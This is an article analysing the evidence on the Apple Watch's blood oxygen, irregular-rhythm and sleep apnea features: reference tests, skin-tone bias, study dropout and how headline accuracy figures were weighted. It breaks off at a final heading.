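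All five studies used another oximeter as the reference test. *Investigating the accuracy of blood oxygen saturation measurements in common consumer smartwatches* (Jiang, Spies and colleagues, 2023), the Duke team's first study, also did. It had 49 participants, nearly all with lung or heart disease. The watch came within 2 percentage points of the reference oximeter, a Masimo clip, on 58% of attempts and read too high on 17%. But the reference readings averaged 95.8%, and none was below 82%.

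In the later experiment, the same model of clip read 1.8 points too high on average compared with arterial blood, and the watch read 3.3 points too high. If the researchers had used the clip as the reference instead, the watch's bias would have looked like about 1.5 points.

The watch can also give healthy people low readings. In *The Apple Watch spO2 sensor and outliers in healthy users*, Schröder, Förster et al. (2023) tested two watches on each of 38 healthy colleagues. Eleven of the 76 watch readings were below 95%, the usual lower limit of normal, while only one reading from the conventional oximeters was. Two watches on the same person differed by 2.35 points on average. A single reading of 93% is therefore weak evidence that a wearer's oxygen is low, and the Duke results suggest it is also weak evidence that it is normal.

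### Skin tone and the missing difference

*Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation* (Miller, Whitney and colleagues, 2026) included many more people with dark skin. The study compared four consumer devices, including an Apple Watch Series 6, with hospital oximeters while 49 healthy adults sat, walked on a treadmill and sat again. When skin pigmentation was measured with an instrument, 17 participants were in the darkest category.

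For each device, the researchers tested whether skin tone was associated with signed error or with absolute error (the error's size regardless of direction). They ran each test with the measured skin angle and again with Fitzpatrick type, for a total of 16 tests, and found no significant effect. The lowest p-value was 0.054, for the Apple Watch's absolute error by Fitzpatrick type. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

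The p-value of 0.054 is weak evidence of bias. If no device were biased and the 16 tests were independent, at least one p-value this low would turn up about 59% of the time. The same comparison using the measured angle gave a p-value of 0.382.

The study also does not show that the watch works as well on dark skin as on light. The lightest Fitzpatrick group had 12 people and the darkest had 11. The study's interval for the watch's average error at rest implies a standard deviation between people of about 1.5 points. With that much variation, a real difference of 1 point between two groups of this size would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate in advance how many people they needed. Their participants also had mostly normal oxygen levels, and the effect of pigment on fingertip devices grows as oxygen falls.

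Showing equality requires a different kind of test, an equivalence test. Researchers first set the largest difference they would tolerate, called the margin. They then have to show that the true difference is smaller, usually by checking that its entire 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

With the same variation between people and a margin of 1.5 points, a study would need about 23 people in each group to give an unbiased watch a 90% chance of passing. A margin of 1 point would require about 50 in each group. With groups of 12 and 11, the watch would pass at the 1.5-point margin only about half the time.

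The margin should reflect how much harm a difference could cause. A margin of 1.5 points, the FDA's draft limit at higher saturations, may be too wide. In the English intensive-care study by Martin and colleagues, average shifts no larger than that accompanied far more missed cases in patients with darker skin.

Apple's white paper reports that its skin-tone groups "did not differ statistically", and its data also make a large average bias unlikely in people like its eight volunteers with dark skin. The watch's average error was 0.20 points in those eight and 0.21 in the other 42. Combining the two published intervals gives a difference of about zero, give or take 1 point. However, staff judged skin tone by eye, so the group of eight may have included few or no people with very dark skin. Some of the eight may also have helped to set the calibration curve.

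The Duke team's 2023 study found weak evidence of an effect in the opposite direction. With its four watches pooled, readings fell about half a point with each darker Fitzpatrick type, relative to the fingertip clip (p = 0.04), but they showed no such trend with measured skin angle. Without blood samples, nobody can tell whether the watches read too low in darker skin or the clip read too high.

### Readings that never appear

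The Apple Watch sometimes gives no reading at all, and how often depends heavily on the situation.

| Study | Situation | Attempts without a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Healthy adults, oxygen lowered to 70%, wrist still | 54 of 1,020 (5%) |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2023 | Mostly patients, at rest | 16 of 144 (11%) |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Healthy adults, oxygen lowered to 60% | 24 of 308 (8%) |
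| The same, true saturation below 88% | | 15 of 165 (9%) |
| Miller and colleagues | Healthy adults, sitting before exercise | 1 of 245 (0.4%) |
| Miller and colleagues | Healthy adults, walking | 244 of 245 (99.6%) |

Apple tells wearers to keep still, so the treadmill result is not a malfunction. But it means the watch is no use for detecting the drop in blood oxygen that some people with lung disease have when they walk.

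A manufacturer can improve its Arms by having the app withhold doubtful readings, since the remaining ones are more accurate. However, this also makes the watch miss more low-oxygen episodes. If a watch recognised 90% of these episodes when it gave a reading, but gave one on only 91% of attempts, it would catch 82% of them overall.

In Apple's data, the watch failed no more often on dark skin (5 of 177 attempts) than on light skin (49 of 843). Other groups may lose more readings. Apple warns on its support page that cold wrists and some tattoos can block the measurement, and that a small percentage of users may never get a reading. Miller and colleagues excluded people with tattoos where the devices were worn, so their figures don't measure how often tattoos block a reading.

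Researchers supervised the measurements in all these studies. None of the studies tested the readings that the watch takes by itself during the day and, if the wearer allows it, during sleep.

### One feature, two versions

Masimo, which made the clip used in the Duke studies, has a patent dispute with Apple. In October 2023 the US International Trade Commission found that Apple had infringed Masimo's patents on light-based measurement and restricted imports of the watches. From January 2024, Apple sold new watches in the United States without the blood oxygen reading.

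A software update on 14 August 2025 restored the blood oxygen reading on the affected Series 9, Series 10 and Ultra 2 watches (Apple, 2025). The watch still collects the sensor data, but the paired iPhone now calculates the result and displays it in the Health app. In April 2026 the commission left in place a judge's finding that the redesign does not infringe the patents, according to the Federal Register's *Certain Light-Based Physiological Measurement Devices and Components Thereof* (2026). Watches from before the ban that had the original feature and watches sold abroad still have it, so two versions are in use under the same name.

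The update went to watches that people already owned, so it left the sensor unchanged. If the iPhone uses the same calibration curve and the same rules for withholding readings, both versions should give the same numbers on the same watch. Apple did not say in its announcement whether it does. Apple could compare the two versions without new blood samples by recording raw signals from a Series 10 and running them through both. In its 2022 study, software similarly processed stored signals after each session.

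Differences between models are harder to resolve. The studies above tested the Series 6 and Series 7, but not the Series 9, Series 10 or Ultra 2 in either version. If Apple changed the lights, the detectors or their layout, researchers would need new arterial samples to check whether the old accuracy figures still hold. An older watch's software can also change. Apple calculated its results with the watchOS 8 algorithm, while Miller and colleagues tested the same model under watchOS 11.5.

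Wrist measurements rely on a weak pulse and require the wearer to keep still, so newer models probably share those limits. The 5-point bias at low oxygen was measured on one model and its software, and a newer watch could have a larger or smaller bias.

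## The irregular rhythm notification and the Apple Heart Study

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers beat chaotically. The pulse becomes irregular, and clots can form in the heart and cause a stroke. The condition often comes and goes without symptoms, so a short electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) in a doctor's office can easily miss it. The Apple Watch checks for it in the background and notifies the wearer if the pulse looks irregular. The studies of the watch's blood oxygen reading had at most a few hundred volunteers each. The Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded and Stanford University ran, tested the rhythm notification on 419,297 people, which is much closer to the scale of the watch's everyday use.

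### From pulse timing to an alert

The watch uses light to detect the pulse, as it does to measure blood oxygen. While the arm is still, it measures the time between successive pulse peaks, as Turakhia, Desai and colleagues explain in *Rationale and design of a large-scale, app-based study to identify cardiac arrhythmias*. This produces a record of pulse rate over time, called a tachogram. Successive gaps between peaks might be 0.84, 0.87 and 0.85 seconds in a healthy person at rest, but 0.62, 1.05 and 0.78 seconds in someone in atrial fibrillation.

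The version of the notification in the study took a one-minute reading, or tachogram, every two hours and switched to every 15 minutes after an irregular one, according to Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* This version alerted the wearer when five of six readings were irregular.

This rule prevents many false alarms. Suppose 5% of a healthy wearer's readings look irregular by chance. If the readings are independent, the probability that at least four of the five after an irregular one are also irregular is about 1 in 33,000. Real errors are less independent, because someone with frequent extra heartbeats may have irregular readings all day.

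The same rule makes the watch miss short episodes. A 30-minute episode has a one-in-four chance of coinciding with a scheduled reading, and even then it ends before the watch can confirm it. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a single continuous episode must last about 75 minutes to cause an alert. They add that Apple has not published the details of later versions.

### From 2,161 alerts to 153 confirmed cases

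Participants had to own an iPhone and an Apple Watch, be at least 22, and report no history of atrial fibrillation. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) monitored them for a median of 117 days and report the results in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*. Anyone who got an alert was supposed to have a video consultation and then wear an ECG patch, the study's reference test, for up to seven days, but most never wore the patch. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 1,216 people missed the consultation, and Medicom (2020) gives the number of patches sent.

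| Stage | People | Share of those alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 | |
| Got an alert | 2,161 (0.52% of those enrolled) | 100% |
| Attended the video consultation | 945 | 44% |
| Received a patch | 658 | 30% |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 | 21% |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | 153 | 7% |

Of the 450 people with usable patches, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing them (97.5% confidence interval 29% to 39%). The other alerts could still have been correct, because people put the patch on an average of 13 days after the alert, and their fibrillation may not have returned during the week they wore it.

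The watch's algorithm kept running silently while people wore the patch, which allowed a more direct check. When the watch would have sent another alert, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment in 84% of cases (95% interval 76% to 92%). People usually quote this figure as the feature's predictive value, but the width of the interval implies that it rests on only about 80 people. Their pulse had become irregular again within days, so they probably had longer or more frequent episodes than most people who got an alert. The predictive value of a first alert may be lower, but no one was having an ECG recorded when their first alert came.

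The result also fell slightly short of a standard that Turakhia and colleagues had set in advance. They wanted the 97.5% confidence interval for the predictive value of single tachograms to start above 70% and extend to at least 75%. The published value was 71%, with an interval from 69% to 74%. The 84% figure was a secondary measure in their plan.

Dropout creates much more uncertainty than these intervals reflect. The true share would be 7% if none of the 1,711 alerted people without a usable patch would have shown fibrillation on one, and 86% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the interval of 29% to 39% accounts only for sampling error among those who returned a patch, not for differences between them and the other alerted people.

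### The missed cases

Calculating the watch's sensitivity requires counting the people with atrial fibrillation it missed. The study sent patches only to people who received alerts, so nobody knows how many of the other 417,136 participants had the condition.

If 34% of everyone who got an alert had the condition, the watch found about 735 cases. Its sensitivity would then be 64% if one in 1,000 of the people without an alert also had the condition, or 15% if one in 100 did. Both figures fit the study's data equally well. Calculating sensitivity from the patch wearers alone would give 100%, because the watch had already flagged all of them.

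Turakhia and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure how often the watch was right not to send an alert. They say continuous ECG monitoring of every participant was not feasible. Monitoring a random sample would have helped, though. If they had sent patches to 2,000 people without alerts and found ten cases, the sensitivity in the example above would be between about 16% and 42%. That range is wide, and wearing a patch for a week would miss some cases, but the result would rule out a claim that the watch catches most cases.

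Stanford Medicine (2019) presented the 0.52% alert rate as easing concerns about over-notification. A low rate is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many irregular rhythms the watch missed.

Researchers can measure sensitivity in people who already have a heart monitor under the skin, since it records continuously whether or not the watch reacts. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* used this design with 30 patients. Only 11 of them had atrial fibrillation during the study, according to the meta-analysis *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, so any estimate of sensitivity per patient would be very uncertain. All 30 had also recently had an episode of at least an hour, which is the kind the watch is best at finding. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) describes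 a trial of two smartwatches in stroke patients, in which sensitivity varied with the length of the episode and with how long patients wore the watches. A single sensitivity figure for the watch would therefore mean little without a description of the patients and their episodes.

### Who took part

The participants were 41 years old on average. Atrial fibrillation is mainly a disease of older people, affecting 5% of Americans over 65 and 10% of those over 80, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025). Jain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) compared the study with the US census in *Digital Strategies for Recruitment to Improve Diversity and Inclusion*.

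| | Apple Heart Study | US population, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or older | 6% | 16% |
| Women | 42% | 49% |
| Black | 8% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 12% | 18% |

The census figures include children, so they understate the study's shortage of older adults. MobiHealthNews reported in *Apple Heart Study results* that 0.16% of participants under 40 received an alert, compared with 3.1% of those aged 65 or older. The older group therefore received roughly 35% of the alerts, although it made up only 6% of the participants.

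Turakhia and colleagues aimed to enrol 75,000 people over 65 and collect at least 503 patches from them, because their main analysis concerned this age group. They enrolled 24,626 and, judging by Medicom's figures, got about 180 usable patches. Of the participants with usable patches, 35% had atrial fibrillation (confidence interval 27% to 43%). This estimate for the age group most at risk therefore rests on about 180 of the study's 419,297 participants.

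Midway through recruitment, an email invited all Apple Watch users to join. Women made up 30% of participants before the email and 52% of those who joined after it, but the average age rose only from 40 to 41. The email could reach only people who already owned the watch. The Project Baseline Health Study, which Jain and colleagues use as a comparison, selected volunteers to resemble the census population and deliberately included more people at high risk. It had only 2,502 participants, but 23% were 65 or older.

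Dropout made the sample even less diverse. *Racial and Ethnic Representation and Study Engagement* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that, after an alert, the odds of completing the first consultation were 39% lower for Black participants, 38% lower for Hispanic participants and 60% lower for Asian participants than for white participants. If the study's 32,275 Black participants had received alerts and returned patches at the average rates, about 35 of them would have supplied usable data, and the real number was probably smaller. With 35 people, an estimate of 34% would have an interval from about 18% to 50%, which is too wide to show whether alerts are as reliable for Black wearers as for white ones.

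### A million participants

Fitbit and Huawei ran similar studies. The figures below come from Johnson and colleagues, except Huawei's follow-up rate, which appears in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* (Kakei, Senoo and colleagues, 2026).

| | Apple | Fitbit | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 | 187,912 |
| Typical age | Mean 41 | Median 47 | Mean 35 |
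| Got an alert | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| Follow-up test | ECG patch, 7 days | ECG patch, 7 days | Consultation, resting ECG and 24-hour ECG |
| Alerted people followed up | 20.8% | 22.4% | 61.8% |

Age probably explains much of the difference in alert rates. Among people aged 65 or older, 3.1% received an alert in the Apple study and 3.6% in the Fitbit study. About a third of the patches in each of these studies showed atrial fibrillation.

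In the Fitbit study, only 67.6% of the people whose patch showed atrial fibrillation had a notification from the device at the time. All of them had received an earlier alert, so the device could evidently detect their fibrillation at least some of the time. Its sensitivity among all wearers with the condition is probably lower.

Together the three studies enrolled more than a million people, but none of them measured sensitivity in its full study population. Enrolling more participants of the same kind would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't change who volunteers, who drops out or who gets the reference test. If people with symptoms are twice as likely to return a patch, they will be overrepresented in the patch data at any sample size, and enrolling more people will only narrow the confidence interval around the same wrong value.

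### An older group in Japan

Kakei and colleagues report on a higher-risk group in the Omron Heart Study, people aged 60 or older who took medication for high blood pressure. Participants used a home blood pressure monitor that also records a 30-second ECG, taking two measurements each morning and two each evening for three months. Of 3,820 people, 1,700 (45%) got at least one "possible AF" alert. Cardiologists confirmed atrial fibrillation in 220 (13%) of those alerted.

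The number of recordings per person helps to explain why the predictive value was only 13%, even in a higher-risk group. Among the 3,600 people without confirmed fibrillation, 1,480 (41%) had a false or unconfirmed alert over roughly 360 recordings each. If errors were independent, a false alarm in 0.15% of recordings would produce that result. A monitor with a specificity of 99.85% per recording can therefore have a specificity of only 59% per person over three months. Apple's five-of-six rule reduces this build-up of errors, but it also misses short episodes.

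In the Omron design, the recording that triggers the alert is itself an ECG, so cardiologists could check it without asking the participant to do anything more. This is a clear advantage over the Apple Heart Study, where alerts went unchecked if participants skipped a consultation or failed to return a patch.

The participants did not learn the cardiologists' conclusions, and only 23.5% of those with an alert saw a doctor about it within three months. People who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of seeing a doctor. If the Apple Heart Study had a similar pattern, its patch wearers had more symptoms than the people who dropped out. After a year, 105 of the 220 people with confirmed fibrillation had reported no diagnosis from their own doctors, though some of them had not answered the second questionnaire.

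### Trials of watch screening

A randomised trial can show what screening adds to ordinary care, even if it can't count every missed case. In the EQUAL trial, Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) assigned 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or older with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* reports that doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 21 of 219 people with the watch (9.6%) and 5 of 218 without it (2.3%), which is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people screened.

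This is good evidence that the watch finds cases ordinary care misses, and it comes from the older, high-risk patients who were scarce in the Apple Heart Study. The alerts still needed checking. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that the team confirmed atrial fibrillation in only 20 of the 37 people whose watch had labelled an ECG as showing it.

EQUAL measured detection rather than health outcomes. The watch group had one stroke and the other group had none, far too few to compare. A trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the stroke rate from 1% to 0.8%.

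More diagnoses do not always lead to fewer strokes, according to the American College of Cardiology's review of trials with other devices. In the Swedish STROKESTOP trial, screening 75- and 76-year-olds with a handheld ECG modestly reduced a combined measure that included stroke and death. In LOOP, a monitor under the skin raised detection from 12.2% to 31.8%, but the difference in strokes and other clots (4.5% with the monitor, 5.6% without) could have been due to chance. GUARD-AF, which used ECG patches on nearly 12,000 people, found almost identical rates of hospital admission for stroke with and without screening, although it stopped early. Treatment also carries risks. In ARTESIA, a trial in people with short episodes found by implanted devices, the anticoagulant apixaban prevented about 0.46 strokes or other clots per 100 patients a year compared with aspirin, but caused about 0.77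 more major bleeds.

With more than 34,000 participants, the Heartline trial is large enough to examine the health outcomes of a programme built around the Apple Watch. Its investigators planned to present the main results in March 2026, according to TCTMD. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) covers how well participants kept to the programme, and Hills, Korjian and colleagues (2026) cover how the trial recruited them. Participants had to be at least 65, which corrects the Apple Heart Study's largest imbalance, its shortage of older people, but they also had to own an iPhone.

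## The sleep apnea notification and its reference test

To validate the sleep apnea notification, Apple gave participants the reference test whether or not the watch alerted them, so it could measure both sensitivity and specificity. The Apple Heart Study had given its reference test only to people who received an alert, so it could not count the cases the watch missed. But the sleep apnea reference test relies on an oximeter, and research from November 2026 suggests that sleep tests of this kind undercount breathing events in Black people.

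### Detecting apnea from wrist movement

An apnea is a pause in breathing during sleep, and a hypopnea is a spell of shallow breathing. Doctors measure the severity of sleep apnea with the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI), the total number of apneas and hypopneas per hour. An AHI below 5 is normal, 5 to 15 is mild, 15 to 30 is moderate, and 30 or more is severe. Apple's notification is meant to detect moderate and severe sleep apnea in undiagnosed adults.

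The sleep apnea notification uses the watch's accelerometer, not its blood oxygen sensor. The accelerometer records movement in three directions and can pick up the small motions that breathing causes at the wrist, as Apple (2024) explains in *Estimating Breathing Disturbances and Sleep Apnea Risk from Apple Watch*. A learned model uses each night's recording to estimate the number of "breathing disturbances" per hour.

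Apple trained the model on 3,936 nights of recordings from 2,160 people who wore the watch and clinical sleep equipment at the same time. Technologists marked every apnea and hypopnea in the clinical recordings, and the model learned to predict these marks from movement. Apple then tested the model on another 2,542 people whose data it had kept separate, and measured a sensitivity of 66.6% and a specificity of 95.9%.

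The watch classifies each night as elevated or not elevated. Every 30 days, if it has values for at least ten nights, it alerts the wearer if at least half of them are elevated. The 30-day periods don't overlap, so someone who wears the watch for nine nights in one period and nine in the next gets no assessment. Roy points out in Sleep Review that the wearer also has to turn the feature on.

Requiring elevated values on at least half the nights protects against false alerts after an unusual night, such as one after heavy drinking, but the protection is weaker with fewer nights. Suppose a healthy wearer has a 20% chance of an elevated value on any night, independently of the others. The chance that at least half the nights are elevated is about 0.1% over 24 nights, the average in Apple's validation study, and about 3% over ten. False alerts may therefore be more common among people who wear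 the watch to bed less often than the study's volunteers did.

### Apple's validation study

Apple enrolled 1,499 adults at several sites in the United States. They wore the watch for up to 30 nights. On at least two of those nights, they also used a home sleep test, a kit that records airflow, breathing effort and blood oxygen. Two technologists scored each test night without seeing each other's results or the watch's. A sleep clinician, also blinded to the watch's results, settled their disagreements.

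Apple set its pass marks in advance. The lower end of the confidence interval had to reach 50% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity.

| Result of the home sleep test | People analysed | Got an alert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 543 | 0 | Specificity 100% |
| Mild apnea | 346 | 31 | Specificity 91.0% |
| Moderate apnea | 205 | 89 | Sensitivity 43.4% |
| Severe apnea | 184 | 164 | Sensitivity 89.1% |

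The notification passed, with an overall sensitivity of 66.3% (95% interval 62.2% to 70.3%) and a specificity of 98.5% (98.0% to 99.0%). It detected nearly nine in ten severe cases but missed more than half of the moderate ones. Doctors recommend treatment for both, even in patients without symptoms.

All 31 false alerts went to people with mild apnea, which doctors also treat if it causes symptoms, and none went to the 543 people with a normal result. This is the study's best finding, because people who get an alert almost always have at least mild apnea.

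Apple chose a cut-off that favours specificity because the feature runs month after month and false alerts build up. If each month's errors were independent, about 17% of people without moderate or severe apnea would get a false alert within a year at a specificity of 98.5%. The real figure is probably lower, because repeat false alerts would tend to go to the same people with mild apnea. Repeated checks might also catch moderate cases that the watch missed at first. But the study covered only one 30-day period, so it can't show how much either effect matters.

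Apple also compared its nightly estimates with the AHI from the home test. For 1,193 of 1,305 people (91.4%), the estimate fell within a zone of acceptable error that widens as the AHI rises. Agreement on a night's AHI does not show that the watch and the technologists counted the same events. *Detection of sleep apnea using only inertial measurement unit signals*, a pilot study of movement data from the Apple Watch, raises this problem with smartwatch studies in general.

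### Reweighting the headline figures

The overall figures are weighted averages, and Apple had good reason to weight them. About 30% of the people analysed had moderate or severe apnea, compared with roughly 10% of adults, so the raw totals would partly reflect whom Apple chose to recruit. But the result depends on the weights. If *w* is the share of moderate cases among all moderate and severe cases, then:

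Sensitivity = *w* × 43.4% + (1 − *w*) × 89.1%

Apple set *w* to one half, weighting moderate and severe cases equally, which gives a sensitivity of 66.3%. If there were two moderate cases for each severe one, sensitivity would be about 59%, and the watch would miss about 410 of every 1,000 people with moderate or severe apnea instead of about 340.

Apple justifies weighting moderate and severe cases equally by saying that the imbalance between them is much smaller than the one between normal and mild results, but that only supports a modest imbalance. The true ratio can't be taken from Apple's volunteers, since the training group had 202 moderate and 110 severe cases, the group used for the first test had 384 and 398, and neither was a random sample. The notification is meant for people without a diagnosis, and severe apnea is more likely to cause symptoms that lead to one, so moderate cases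 probably make up a larger share of undiagnosed apnea than of all apnea.

At two to one, the confidence interval would run from about 54% to 63%, and the notification would still pass. At three to one, sensitivity would be about 55% and the lower end of the interval would be just below 50%, so the notification would fail.

For specificity, Apple gave people with normal results five times the weight of people with mild apnea:

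Specificity = (5/6) × 100% + (1/6) × 91.0% = 98.5%

The unweighted specificity is 96.5%, and a ratio of two to one would give 97.0%. A drop from 98.5% to 97.0% doubles the rate of false alerts. If 10% of users have moderate or severe apnea and sensitivity is 66.3%, that drop would reduce the share of alerts that are correct from 83% to 71%.

Apple calls the five-to-one ratio conservative, meaning that normal results may be even more common among adults in general. The ratio would be lower among older and heavier people, who have more mild apnea. Because of this spectrum effect, the 98.5% specificity may not hold for wearers in these groups.

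Weighting may also explain why specificity seemed to improve from 95.9% in Apple's first test to 98.5% in its second. Without weighting, the second figure is 96.5%, close to the first. The first test also averaged fewer than three nights per person, too few for the ten-night rule to work as it does on a customer's watch.

### Missing participants and missing subgroup figures

Of the 1,499 people who enrolled, 1,278 are in the main results. The FDA's clearance summary, hosted by the consulting firm Innolitics, shows that 161 of the other 221 had no usable sleep test. The remaining 60 had a sleep test result but not enough data from the watch.

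These 60 were spread unevenly across the categories. Subtracting the number of people analysed from the number enrolled in each category shows that the study lost 17 of 201 people with severe apnea (8.5%) and 16 of 559 with normal results (2.9%), a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Perhaps people with severe apnea sleep more restlessly or take the watch off more often.

In daily use, a watch without enough data sends no notification, even if the wearer has sleep apnea. Counting these wearers as missed cases lowers sensitivity further.

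| Moderate cases per severe case | People analysed by Apple | Counting people without enough watch data as missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 58.7% | 54.7% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 51.3% |

The second column shows only how well the model works when it has data. The third is closer to what a person with undiagnosed apnea can expect from the product, although customers may wear the watch less regularly than study volunteers.

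Apple reports that accuracy was "comparable" across age, sex, race, ethnicity and body mass index, and the FDA summary calls it "similar", but neither gives accuracy figures for each group. According to the FDA summary, the study included 347 Black participants (23.1%), 103 Asian participants (6.9%) and 153 people aged 65 or older (10.2%). Apple set enrolment targets for skin tone, but neither document gives the number of people with each skin tone.

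These groups were small enough that sensitivity described as "comparable" could still differ substantially between them. If apnea was as common among Black participants as in the whole study, about 90 of them counted towards sensitivity. The 95% interval for their weighted sensitivity would extend 8 or 9 percentage points either side of the estimate, and a true gap of 10 points between Black and white participants would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. For Asian participants, the margin would be about 15 points either side. One additional table would have been enough to report the subgroup results with their intervals.

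### The higher of two nights

Apple classified each person by the higher AHI of their two test nights. Apnea varies from night to night, so this choice can affect a person's classification. In a 2026 study of Samsung's apnea feature, 21 of 147 people had an AHI of 15 or more on only one of two laboratory nights. Apple's rule would have put all 21 in the moderate or severe group.

If a person's AHI varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 5 events per hour, the higher of two nights will exceed their usual level by nearly 3 on average, so someone who usually has an AHI of 13 would often count as a moderate case. The watch would probably not notify them, because it requires half of the nights to be elevated, and the study would record a miss.

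The 43.4% sensitivity may therefore understate how well the watch finds people whose apnea is moderate on most nights. The rule also makes specificity look better, because an alert counts as correct if either night reached 15 events per hour. A longer reference test, perhaps a week, would give a fairer comparison with a feature that uses a month of data.

### Oxygen and the 4% rule

An apnea is a near-complete loss of airflow for at least ten seconds, whether or not blood oxygen falls. A hypopnea is a partial loss, and Apple's technologists counted one only if blood oxygen also fell by at least 4 percentage points. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine also allows a looser rule, under which a fall of 3 points or a brief awakening visible in the brain's electrical activity is enough. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses only the 4-point rule, so Apple's choice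 has a practical justification.

The choice also makes it hard to compare products. The Withings Sleep Analyser, a sensor that goes under the mattress, had 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity in an early study cited by *Zero burden multi night monitoring with AI enabled technology*. Its validation studies used the looser rule, which counts more people as having apnea, so the Withings and Apple figures don't show how the two devices would perform against the same reference test.

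Under the 4% rule, a partial loss of airflow counts as a hypopnea only if the oximeter shows oxygen falling by at least 4 points. Some oximeters read too high in dark skin, and the error tends to grow as oxygen falls, which makes the fall look smaller than it is. If the error is 1 point at 96% and 1.5 points at 92%, the oximeter shows a fall from 97% to 93.5%, and the hypopnea isn't counted. A constant error wouldn't affect the count, because the rule depends on the difference between readings.

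Ali Azarbarzin of Mass General Brigham and colleagues looked for this effect in two American studies, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Sleep Heart Health Study. Healthcare in Europe reports that they first identified breathing events from airflow alone, then checked how many met the 4% rule. The share was 21% lower in Black participants than in white participants in MESA, and 20% lower in the Sleep Heart Health Study. When the researchers scored severity by the heart's response to each event, they found no comparable gap.

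A loss of this size can change a diagnosis. Someone who has 4 apneas and 12 hypopneas an hour has an AHI of 16, which is classed as moderate. If the oximeter misses a fifth of the hypopneas, the measured AHI is 13.6, which is classed as mild.

The heart-rate result makes it unlikely that Black participants simply had milder disturbances. It doesn't prove that the oximeters were wrong, because these participants' oxygen may really have fallen less. Haemoglobin gives up oxygen slowly at first, so a person who starts from a higher saturation loses fewer points during the same pause in breathing. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* found that average overnight saturation was 1.6 points higher in Black patients than in white patients after adjustment. Either an oximeter that reads too high or a real difference would produce this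 result, and only arterial blood samples taken during sleep could show which it was.

In 2023, Azarbarzin's group presented an earlier analysis of 1,955 people in MESA. The American Thoracic Society's *The Severity of Sleep Apnea May Be Underestimated in Black Patients* (2023) reports that oxygen fell less per breathing pause in Black participants, and quotes Azarbarzin as saying that factors other than the oximeter might explain the difference. According to MDedge, the Black and white participants had a similar AHI under a 3% rule, about 19 events an hour.

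The 2026 study adds evidence on health outcomes. In Black participants, severity scored by heart rate was associated with cardiovascular events or death in both studies, while severity scored by oxygen was not significantly associated with these outcomes. This suggests that oxygen-based scoring misses something important, whatever the cause. However, one result can be significant and the other non-significant by chance, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem.

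### How a biased reference test can hide a model's errors

If the oximeter in a reference test undercounts events in one group, the study will label some people's moderate apnea as mild. The accuracy figures for any model tested against those labels will be wrong, and a worse model can score higher than a better one.

Suppose 1,000 people belong to the affected group and 150 of them have moderate or severe apnea. The reference test identifies 120 of these cases and misses the other 30, mostly borderline ones. Two models each flag 88 of the 120 identified cases and 10 of the 850 people without the condition. The first model also flags 12 of the 30 missed cases, while the second flags none of them because it has learned the reference test's error.

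| | Model without the reference test's error | Model that shares the error |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 100 of 150 | 88 of 150 |
| True sensitivity | 67% | 59% |
| Measured sensitivity | 88 of 120 (73%) | 88 of 120 (73%) |
| True specificity | 840 of 850 (98.8%) | 840 of 850 (98.8%) |
| Measured specificity | 858 of 880 (97.5%) | 870 of 880 (98.9%) |

The study overstates the sensitivity of both models because the calculation leaves out the hardest cases. It also ranks them in the wrong order, because it counts the better model's 12 extra correct alerts as false positives. The model that misses more people therefore appears more specific and no less sensitive. Blinding the technologists would not correct this, since the error is in the signal they score, and a larger sample would not correct it either.

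Any claim that this happened in Apple's study is an inference. Azarbarzin and colleagues did not examine Apple's recordings, and only some oximeters have the problem. Apple doesn't report how accurate the oximeter in its home test was on dark skin. But Apple used the 4% rule in both training and validation, so any bias in the rule could have affected both.

The effect on training was probably small. About 9% of the people in Apple's training group were Black. If their recordings lacked a fifth of the events, the total number of events would fall by only about 2%, assuming similar rates of apnea. The model receives movement data and no information about skin colour, so it would mostly learn the pattern from everyone else. It could learn to undercount events in Black wearers specifically only if their movement data differed in some way, for example because of body size.

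Apple's model is therefore likely to resemble the first one in the table. The main problem would then be with the test, which would count some correct alerts for Black participants as false. Apple's finding of comparable specificity by race is too imprecise to rule this out. The study had perhaps 80 Black participants with mild apnea, and about seven of them would have received an alert at the overall rate, so a few extra alerts would not have stood out.

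Apple could check whether the supposed false alerts in participants with darker skin went to people who had frequent breathing events. Technologists could rescore the stored recordings by airflow alone, so Apple would not need to recruit new participants.

The same bias could mislead a wearer after a correct alert. A doctor would normally order a sleep test, which may apply the 4% rule with a similar oximeter. If the test returns an AHI of 13, the doctor and patient may conclude that the watch was wrong.

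### A study that found no racial difference

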